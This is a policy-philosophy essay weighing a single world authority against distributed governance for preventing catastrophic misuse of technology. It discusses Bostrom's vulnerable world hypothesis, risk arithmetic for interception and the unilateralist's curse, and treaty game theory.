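# Singleton or Distributed Governance: Which Better Prevents Catastrophic Misuse of Advanced Technology

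## What a singleton is, and what a partial one would be

Nuclear weapons can already cause damage on the scale of a whole civilisation, and other technologies may come to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on what very rapid progress in AI would bring, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that may follow. Political theorists and philosophers disagree about who could stop a state, a sect or one person from using such a weapon. Some hold that only a single supreme authority could do so reliably. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) calls a world order with such an authority a "singleton". Others think that many independent bodies can do it together by sharing rules and watching one another.

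The dispute predates nuclear weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces it from Dante, who argued that two rulers of equal rank need a third above them to judge their quarrels, to Hobbes, who thought that states could live without a common ruler because their rivalry caused less misery than people suffer with no state at all. That comparison is harder to make once several states hold thermonuclear weapons. Campbell Craig points out in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that no authority today can prevent those states from using them.

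### Catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by a state, a group or an individual in a way that causes damage on the scale of a civilisation. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) defines damage on that scale as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold is just as far beyond experience, since world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

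So the term excludes ordinary war, even very terrible war. A nuclear first strike large enough to cross the threshold counts, even if the government that orders it acts only from fear that the enemy will strike first. Some groups do act from malice, though. Bostrom notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them.

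Accidents are a separate matter. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Better calculation might have prevented that, but policing could not have. Some cases are less clear. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning of a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and testing the bomb anyway because Germany might build one first. They don't want the destruction, but they knowingly risk it under pressure from a rival, and an authority able to restrain both sides would help. Bostrom therefore classes the case under perverse incentives and reserves "accident" for disasters that would have happened even if the actors had been well coordinated.

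### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. He uses it to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain must include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could challenge it.

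A singleton can take many forms. One is world government in the usual sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as all humankind under one common political authority. Bostrom's list includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. It also includes two cases without a ruler: a world whose advanced cultures have all converged on the same values, and the universal spread of a moral code that enforces itself. A singleton could contain many people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. All these varieties can solve global coordination problems. The EA Forum's entry on the term describes this shared feature as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent".

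This breadth can make the case for a singleton trivial. If shared values can make up an "agency", then a world of thousands of independent bodies that all kept the same rules perfectly might count as a singleton. The claim that only a singleton can reliably prevent catastrophic misuse would then be close to true by definition. People can meaningfully disagree about the claim only if the question is about institutions, specifically whether some body exists that can overrule all the others.

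Other writers use the word more narrowly than Bostrom. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, credits him with the term and applies it to a global mechanism with enough authority to prevent competitive AI development. Such a mechanism could leave taxes and borders entirely to states, and would then lack the second of the two powers in Bostrom's 2005 definition.

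Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

### Distributed governance and the partial singleton

In distributed governance, many independent bodies (states, firms, professions, citizens) control a danger through shared rules, with no authority that can impose a decision on all of them. The bodies may still be powerful and the rules effective.

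A partial singleton falls between the two. It acts as one effective agency for a limited set of dangers and leaves everything else to many independent powers. "Partial singleton" is a working term, as the literature has no settled name for this arrangement. One example would be a body that could enter any laboratory on Earth to look for one class of pathogen, and close the laboratory over the host state's objections, but had no say over that state's taxes, borders or schools.

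Bostrom and Craig describe similar ideas. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues for a global capacity to settle conflicts that would lead to devastation if left unresolved, and adds that this capacity need not extend to making states cooperate on many other issues. Craig allows for a relatively weak world state that would take over all nuclear weapons, stop anyone from building more and perhaps do little else.

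A partial singleton differs from a full singleton that rarely intervenes, because if the partial one tried to widen its remit, it would face independent powers strong enough to refuse. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that its subjects would hardly notice from day to day, because it enforced only a few background conditions such as security. Life under that machine might feel the same as life under a partial singleton for a century, but the machine could widen its remit whenever it chose.

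### Three tests

Any arrangement against catastrophic misuse, from a gentlemen's agreement to a world state, has to face three tests.

**Coverage** means reaching every actor who matters. How hard this is depends on the technology. When Bostrom wrote in 2019, nine states had nuclear weapons and no non-state group was believed to have them. If a single malicious release of some future pathogen could kill billions, the actors who matter would include anyone with the skill to make it, and one state that failed to police its own territory would expose all the others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes the same point about AI, that a regulatory gap in one country can become a risk to the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

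**Does it stop attempts before they do harm?** Punishment afterwards is no use against people who accept their own death as part of the plan, and it does little good if there are a billion victims. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* finds that the world lacks international mechanisms that governments could activate quickly to halt a danger from AI. An institution created only in response to a catastrophe also comes too late to prevent it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), also on AI governance, holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, and the United Nations, which followed the Second.

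A singleton could itself misuse advanced technology if no one can restrain it. A forum post titled *Singleton* predicts that a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks, but counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence alongside bioweapons.

Reaching every actor quickly takes power, and whoever holds that power can misuse it. A design that does well on the tests of coverage and timing therefore usually makes the test of restraint harder to meet.

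### Four cases

The United Nations Security Council has a wide mandate over international peace and security, and Bostrom ranks the UN with the League as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, however, and all five have nuclear weapons. The Council can authorise force against a small state or a sect. It cannot do so against the governments with the largest arsenals, or against a client that one of them chooses to shield. That is a failure of coverage at the point where the weapons are. (The veto is also a crude form of restraint, since no majority can turn the Council against a permanent member.)

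American officials saw the gap early. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in June 1946, would have had the Council act against any state with an illicit atomic project, with "no veto" on this matter. That would have been a step towards a partial singleton. According to Craig, there was no chance that Stalin would accept the plan, because he had such a project and knew that Washington was aware of it.

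A dominant superpower does better on timing because it can act without first assembling a coalition. Bostrom grants that, for his argument about dangerous technology, a superpower dominant enough to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. No superpower has yet been that dominant. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Craig doubts that other states would consent to greater dominance, because illiberal nuclear powers would reject any order that amounted to a Pax Americana. The superpower is probably the worst of the four cases on restraint, because the more completely it passes the coverage test, the fewer outsiders remain who could check it.

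A professional taboo sits at the other extreme. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on the subject. Bostrom notes that anyone in that position faces a dilemma, because colleagues will not stay silent without a reason, but giving them the reason spreads the dangerous idea. The risk also grows with the number of researchers. If each of 100 researchers has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent; with 500 researchers it is above 99 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors call a related effect the "unilateralist's curse", in which people who share the same goals but judge differently end up taking an unwise step because any one of them can take it alone. A taboo can also fade. Craig observes that if people are free to come to see nuclear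 weapons as barbaric, they are free to change their minds again later. A taboo does at least create little power that would need restraining, because it gives nobody an army.

A treaty with inspectors, unlike a taboo, gives states a way to find out whether others are keeping the rule. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American proposal from early 1946 that preceded the Baruch Plan, called for international agencies to inspect and regulate atomic energy everywhere, with a gradual handover of American materials and facilities to a UN commission. Washington shelved the idea for fear of Soviet cheating. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a "99% guarantee" was not good enough. Their worry was partly about detection, which is only half of the timing test. When inspectors find a violation, an ordinary treaty leaves the response to other governments, which may not agree on one. It also doesn't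 cover states that never signed. A treaty becomes a partial singleton in a stiffer version that Bostrom mentions, where the global institution keeps nuclear weapons of its own as a buffer against any state that tries to break out.

### A scale with at least two dimensions

Enforcement arrangements range by degrees from inspectors who write reports to inspectors backed by an arsenal, and theorists have long recognised positions in between. Kant thought a world republic was out of reach in the conditions of his time and proposed a federation that would secure each state's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state. The political theorist Daniel Deudney coined "negarchy" for an order that rests on mutual restraints. A Carnegie Council review contrasts it with anarchy, where authoritative order is absent, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination. Deudney's article *The Philadelphian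 system* (1995) gives the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a historical example.

A single scale from anarchy to world state still leaves out too much, because an authority can have a broad remit but little power to carry it out, or a narrow remit and a lot of power.

| Arrangement | Remit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Professional taboo | One line of research | The disapproval of colleagues |
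| Treaty with inspectors | One class of weapon | Exposure; further penalties depend on other states |
| Security Council | International peace and security | Potentially strong, but none against a permanent member |
| Dominant superpower | Whatever it cares about | Strong against weak states, poor against nuclear rivals |
| Partial singleton | A short list of dangers | Enough to overrule any state on those dangers |
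| Singleton | All major features of its domain | Enough to defeat any challenger |

Enforcement could itself be split into two capacities, restraining governments and restraining individuals. Bostrom stresses that anarchy is a matter of degree and exists at both levels, since no authority reliably restrains states and even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. A body that could restrain a great power might still miss one person working in a rented laboratory.

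The partial singleton is the contested row, because it is unclear whether a remit can stay narrow once enforcement is strong. Craig argues that a world government without a monopoly on war-making weapons could not coerce existing states, and would end in war with a nuclear power or in collapse. If that is right, authority over even one weapon may require enough force to defeat any opponent, and little except its charter would then keep the authority within its remit. Deudney replies, as Craig reports it, that a world government has no foreign enemies, so its founders could build it without the military apparatus that makes ordinary states dangerous to their citizens. This reply has some force against the comparison with nation-states, but it does less to explain how such a government would disarm a nuclear power that refused.

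### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can settle these questions by looking at a singleton, because there has never been one. The 2012 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry says that world government has "arguably" not existed so far, and a singleton must meet a higher standard, since it must also be safe from every challenger. Catastrophic misuse, at the threshold given above, has not happened either.

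The remaining evidence is of several kinds, each with its own gap. Theory can show what follows from assumptions about motives and incentives, but not whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments test how real people act in shared dilemmas, but only for small sums of money. The history of arms agreements involves the right stakes but mostly concerns states, so it provides little evidence about lone individuals. Monitoring records show what inspectors and police caught, but they show what was missed only when it came to light some other way. Measurements of how fast attacks and outbreaks unfold, and how fast institutions act, bear directly on the timing test. Dictatorships and empires show what concentrated power does, but each had neighbours who might invade, compete or take in refugees, and a singleton would have none. Designs for authorities limited to dangerous technology are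 largely untried.

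## Theory: why a loosely governed world might fail

The vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom set out in 2019, is the best-known argument that the present order of independent states will one day fail to contain a dangerous technology. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because people have taken little care over what they invent. People also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

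The hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation again means the loss of 15 per cent of humanity or a comparable economic collapse, well short of extinction. The default condition has three features:

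- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on their territory to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

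The argument for expecting disaster assumes that a technology capable of devastating civilization remains to be discovered, that someone will want to use it or feel forced to, that today's police and institutions won't stop them, and that no other remedy will arrive in time. Critics have mostly disputed the first and last of these assumptions.

### Easy nukes

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this first might ban nuclear physics. It would then face Szilard's dilemma, because explaining the ban could reveal the danger, but silence would leave the unemployed physicists guessing at the reason. Scientists abroad would also discover the method independently.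 Confiscating the ingredients would be difficult too, because a modern economy needs metal, and broken glass would remain easy to find for a long time. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon many cities and the state keeps order through informants, raids and executions on the spot. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

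Before the 1930s nobody knew which of these worlds they lived in. Expertise was no great help even later. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with sands of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, and the idea would strike them as absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, one of them could set the plains alight. (Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations.)

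Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. The two hypotheses aren't exact opposites. A technology that was bound to kill a fifth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's definition, but the world could still be friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen treats the hypotheses as two regions of a continuum and doubts that anyone can test either in the usual way. The invention of a cheap means of ending civilisation would refute the friendly hypothesis, but it wouldn't prove that the disaster had been near-inevitable.

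Many technology enthusiasts take the friendly world for granted, as Nielsen did for most of his life. A century of surprises in physics and biology is some reason to stop doing so, but not a strong one, because it shows that nature holds dangerous surprises, not that any of them is cheap enough for a sect to use. Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

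### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the damage comes about. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction has become so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. This can happen when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or when extreme harm is moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

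A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors both the means to cause devastation and a reason to use it. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because its missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived largely unharmed, and both sides would have known it. People disagree about how close the real Cold War came to disaster. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while the international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was very low throughout the Cold War.

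In Type-2b, a great many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fixed share of their income but ruins civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of under 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people. Type-0 covers accidents in Bostrom's strict sense, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

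| Type | Who does the damage | Catastrophic misuse? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals and small groups | Yes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few states or other powerful actors | Yes | Global governance |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people, each a little | No | Global governance, plus policing if the acts are hard to observe |
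| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning actors, by accident | No | Caution from the first to try it and from all who follow |

Policing and global governance address different threats. A government that could watch every citizen could still launch a first strike on another state, and Bostrom suspects that tighter domestic control might make this more likely, since the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. A global body able to restrain governments might still miss a lone attacker, so every state would also have to police its own territory, and someone would have to compel reluctant states to do so. Bostrom concludes that ubiquitous surveillance (his most extreme sketch is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras) and effective global governance would together stabilise most vulnerabilities. He also thinks that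 people may need to build these capacities in advance because warning times could be short.

Bostrom offers this conclusion as only one reason in favour of stronger governance, weighted roughly by the probability that the hypothesis is true. He deliberately says almost nothing about the costs, though he acknowledges that a bad ideology might capture a world government permanently, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the costs. The economist Robin Hanson objects to treating the benefits separately in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He thinks that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the far future should look for new costs as well, and he borrows a warning from lawyers that "bad cases make bad law".

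The hypothesis also does not settle whether a singleton or distributed governance is better. It predicts disaster unless civilisation moves far enough out of the default condition, and a network of states that reliably policed their own laboratories and one another would have done so. The argument for a singleton requires the further claim that only a supreme authority could be reliable enough.

### Have small actors become deadlier?

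Hanson is sceptical of the view, held by many people in the technology world, that guns, germs, planes and hacking enable small groups to cause more and more destruction. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms.

Kevin Kelly's *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012) proposes as a law that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. After asking weapons experts, Kelly put the number that one attacker can kill in the hundreds, whether by old means such as fire and poison or by new ones such as drones. Larger death tolls require more people. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or one to three per employee. Kelly adds that a project that needs many helpers meets more resistance.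 He admits that he made no systematic count.

Anders Sandberg, who has written with Bostrom, reported a similar result in a 2018 post that Hanson quotes. Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But he also found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

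Figures on terrorism also support this. War on the Rocks cites research by Ramón Spaaij in which lone attackers killed 0.62 people per incident, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Terrorism as a whole grew deadlier over the period, but lone attacks did not. Spaaij's data exclude the 2011 attacks in Norway. CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* recounts that Anders Breivik killed 77 people in one day in those attacks.

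Such attackers have become more common. According to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of the Self-Radicalised Lone Wolf Terrorist*, people with no link to a terrorist group carried out under 5 per cent of attacks in the West in the mid-1970s and over 70 per cent between 2014 and 2018. More recently, Vision of Humanity attributed 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West over five years to lone actors, and counted 52 terrorist incidents there in 2024, up from 32 the year before. More people are attempting attacks, but there is no sign that each can do more harm.

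This is a fair answer to the claim that the world is becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who worries about a sudden jump, because we would expect a flat record until a black ball turns up. Kelly's calculation for the atomic bomb also counts everyone who built it, although a single aircrew dropped each one. A reader of Hanson's blog made a related point, that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to develop. The need for large teams protects the world only as long as using a weapon takes roughly as many people as inventing it, and a pathogen that copies itself might take fewer people to use than to invent.

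### The arithmetic of interception

How good would policing have to be? Suppose that *N* actors have the means to cause a catastrophe, that each has a yearly chance *q* of attempting it, and that the authorities stop a share *s* of attempts. The expected number of successes per year is then

*N* × *q* × (1 − *s*),

and the chance of at least one success in *T* years is

1 − exp(−*N* *q* (1 − *s*) *T*).

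If each of a million empowered actors had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting catastrophic misuse in any given year, the world would face one attempt a year on average. The results over 50 years are as follows.

| Empowered actors | Interception rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |
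| 10,000 | 90% | 0.05 | 5% |

A police force that stopped nine plots in ten would almost certainly fail here, although its record would be superb by ordinary standards. The last row shows that 5 per cent can also be reached by cutting the number of people with access from a million to 10,000, which has the same effect as raising the interception rate from 90 to 99.9 per cent. Licences, background checks and a small number of closely watched suppliers can therefore replace near-perfect policing, as long as the dangerous step depends on something scarce. In the "easy nukes" world nothing is scarce, so this option is unavailable.

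Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same model without interception. The median time to catastrophe is about 0.7/(*N* × *q*) years, where *N* is the number of people able to cause one and *q* is each person's yearly chance of doing so. Sotos estimated how many people might one day have the relevant skills by counting authors in PubMed, a database of medical research. About 1.56 million names appeared on papers about genetic techniques over eight years, and nearly 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the equation to the smaller group. If each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median time to catastrophe would be 3.8 years. If creating the plague cost a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could afford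 it, and the median time would rise to 251 years.

These figures are only illustrative. Sotos says that far fewer people than that engineer organisms today, and nobody has measured *q*. The model also assumes that one success is enough, which is true of only some technologies. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city of a million, about 1,200 would have to succeed to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would limit the loss to 80 cities, or about 1 per cent of the world's population. If each instead tried to release a pathogen that could kill billions, police who stopped 99.99 per cent would still miss 0.8 attempts on average.

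For a nuclear war between great powers, the interception rate is close to zero, since nobody can arrest a president who is about to give the order. Sotos puts the number of actors at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival time of 1,000 years, each could have at most a 0.035 per cent chance per year of starting such a war. Preventing one therefore depends almost entirely on the incentives that leaders face.

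The formula assumes that attempts are independent of one another, and that failures to stop them are too. Real attempts would probably cluster, because a first attack shows others that it can be done. For a given average number of attempts, clustering lowers the chance of at least one success and raises the chance of many at once. It is therefore a greater concern for weapons that each destroy one city than for pathogens, where a single release could be catastrophic.

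Linked failures in policing can change the risk far more. Suppose a monitoring system has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it miss every attempt, but otherwise stops them all. Its average interception rate is 90 per cent, as in the first row of the table, but the 50-year risk is about 10 per cent instead of 99. A hidden flaw can also make the risk higher than officials expect. If they believe their system stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it stops only 90 per cent, the risk is about 14 per cent instead of 5.

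On this model, distributed monitoring works very well where the bodies' coverage overlaps, but badly where only one body watches each region. If three bodies each watched every actor, and each missed one attempt in ten for unrelated reasons, together they would miss only one in a thousand, which is the near-perfect rate in the table. If they instead divided the world between them, an attacker could move to the territory of the weakest.

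### Would better people help?

Fewer would-be destroyers would mean a lower *q*, and halving *q* in the formula halves the expected number of successes. Yet Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Halving the number of would-be destroyers (the residual) may reduce the risk by much less than half, because the number needed for devastation is uncertain. Bostrom thinks that if a new invention lets an average person kill a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number needed could therefore be anything from one to many thousands, with about the same probability for each factor of ten (a log-uniform prior). Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between half the residual's present size and its full size.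 That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, of an order of magnitude. If the whole range spans three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, and if it spans six, by 5 per cent. With a residual of 8,000 people, the range is 3.9 orders and the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

The same reasoning applies equally to half-measures in policing. The risk depends on the number of actors multiplied by the share with murderous motives and the share of attempts that get through, so halving any one of these brings the same small gain. Policing and access controls look better than moral improvement only because someone might conceivably cut the share of successful attempts a thousandfold, or the number of people with access a hundredfold, while nobody knows how to make murderous people a thousand times rarer. Motives matter more where the actors are few. Screening the staff of a handful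 of laboratories could delay misuse while a technique is still hard to use, and Bostrom thinks it would help a great deal if even a few nuclear powers came to regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

The size of the residual may also depend on how people are governed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of their members. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If harsh surveillance raised the interception rate from 90 to 99 per cent but embittered enough people to multiply *q* by ten, the gain and the loss would cancel out. Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect, and a novel is weak evidence for it, but any plan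 that relies on policing has to allow for the effect.

### Mistakes made in good faith

Even well-meaning people can act dangerously because of the unilateralist's curse, which also threatens professional taboos. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of *N* agents estimates the value of an initiative and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

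If an initiative has a true value of −1 and agents' estimates of that value have errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. In one of the paper's scenarios, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying aerosols, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

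The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can block an initiative. If a proposal is worth +1 and each of five members can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58 per cent, even if all five care only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example of this problem. Loose governance can therefore lead to too little action when it requires unanimity, as well as too much when anyone may act alone.

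A single decision-maker would be wrong 16 per cent of the time in either case. A majority vote among five would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel out. The curse is therefore a reason for binding collective decisions, but not for rule by a single decision-maker. The vote has to be binding because a non-binding one would not stop a country like the one the paper describes, which takes part in a vote on geoengineering while planning to go ahead whatever the result.

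Less formal remedies sometimes work. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Agents who understand the curse can also correct for it without talking to each other, by acting only when their own estimate of an action's value is well above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes this point against people who treat the curse as a general defect of collective action.

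Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Its argument may well be right about science and politics in general, but it is weaker for catastrophic technology, where a single mistake could outweigh a long run of unexpected benefits.

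### Looking into the urn

If people could recognise civilisation-destroying technologies, which Bostrom calls "black balls", before inventing them, they might need neither universal policing nor a world authority. Ćirković finds it odd that Bostrom treats invention as almost random and then proposes to control its results. He would map the possible technologies and their dependencies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches in advance. The map wouldn't have to include every detail, just as a mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car, only what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail.

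Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests that the balls in the urn could have different textures, which would give some clue to their colour before they are drawn, and he recommends slowing dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones. Some dangers are easy to recognise, such as new methods that would make it cheaper to enrich uranium. Others, like Nielsen's burning sands, can't be foreseen until someone understands the science, and by then the people making the map have the dangerous knowledge themselves. Nielsen admits that such problems attract him as a scientist, and thinks researchers should resist the attraction. Someone would also have to enforce the map's limits on research, though the map could reduce the number of things to police, which would suit an authority with a narrow remit.

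Other critics argue that society should develop technology faster. They point out that one invention can make another safe, as good vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the harm from a biological attack. If every dangerous technology has at least one such antidote, a society that develops many technologies at once is more likely to have the antidote when it needs it. Faster progress would also shorten the time between a danger and the defence against it. Regulators might hold back antidotes along with the dangers because they can't reliably tell them apart.

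Drawing many balls at once helps only a little. In an urn of 100 balls with one danger and one antidote, the danger comes out before the antidote half the time if people draw one ball at a time. If they draw ten at a time, the danger still comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote 45 per cent of the time. With ten dangers, each with its own antidote, and single draws, the chance that every antidote comes out before its danger is 1 in 1,024.

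Developing antidotes faster reduces the risk more. Suppose that, while a danger has no antidote, a successful attack would occur once every ten years on average. A ten-year wait for the antidote then carries a 63 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a one-year wait about 10 per cent. But defences must also reach people. Sotos points out that unless people can be vaccinated in advance, someone must detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the disease takes hold. Faster invention shortens only some of those steps, and the same rapid progress may increase the number of people able to attack. The argument also depends on every danger having an antidote, and Bostrom thinks there may never be one for nuclear weapons.

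## Theory: how rules can hold without a ruler

Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes one without a ruler, a universal moral code that enforces itself. He suggests that such a code could tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once it has enough followers, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. This works only if it is feasible to monitor and enforce compliance. Bostrom would count the code as a singleton only if it were also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

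Whether people gain from honest membership depends heavily on monitoring, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that keeping the code makes a person 2 points worse off, and that good treatment from everybody makes them 10 points better off. If followers always recognise people who only pretend to keep the code, honest members gain overall once more than 20 per cent of people have joined. If followers recognise only half the pretenders, the threshold for honesty to be the better choice rises to 40 per cent. If they recognise fewer than one in five, pretending is better than complying even when everyone else is honest. The earliest followers also need some other reason to join, such as conviction, because there are too few of them to reward one another.

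No institution in this world can overrule the others, so in institutional terms the code is distributed governance. Bostrom in effect grants that distributed governance could do what a world state does if the two conditions hold. Game theory gives a more exact idea of when they would hold.

### Why a state might keep its word

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. If they play only once, both cheat. Barrett (1999), writing on international cooperation, calls decentralisation in the one-round game "fatal to the collective good".

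Repetition changes this. Suppose two states have promised not to build a weapon. Each gets 3 per round while both keep the promise. A state that cheats gets 5 until the other finds out, and after that the other retaliates for good and the cheat gets 1 per round. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if leaders are impatient, or if they may not be there for the next round. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) if the other state notices after one round. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

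δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So a state that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep its word, even though no higher authority forces it to.

Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If cheating goes undetected for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery | Least δ at which the promise holds |
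|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
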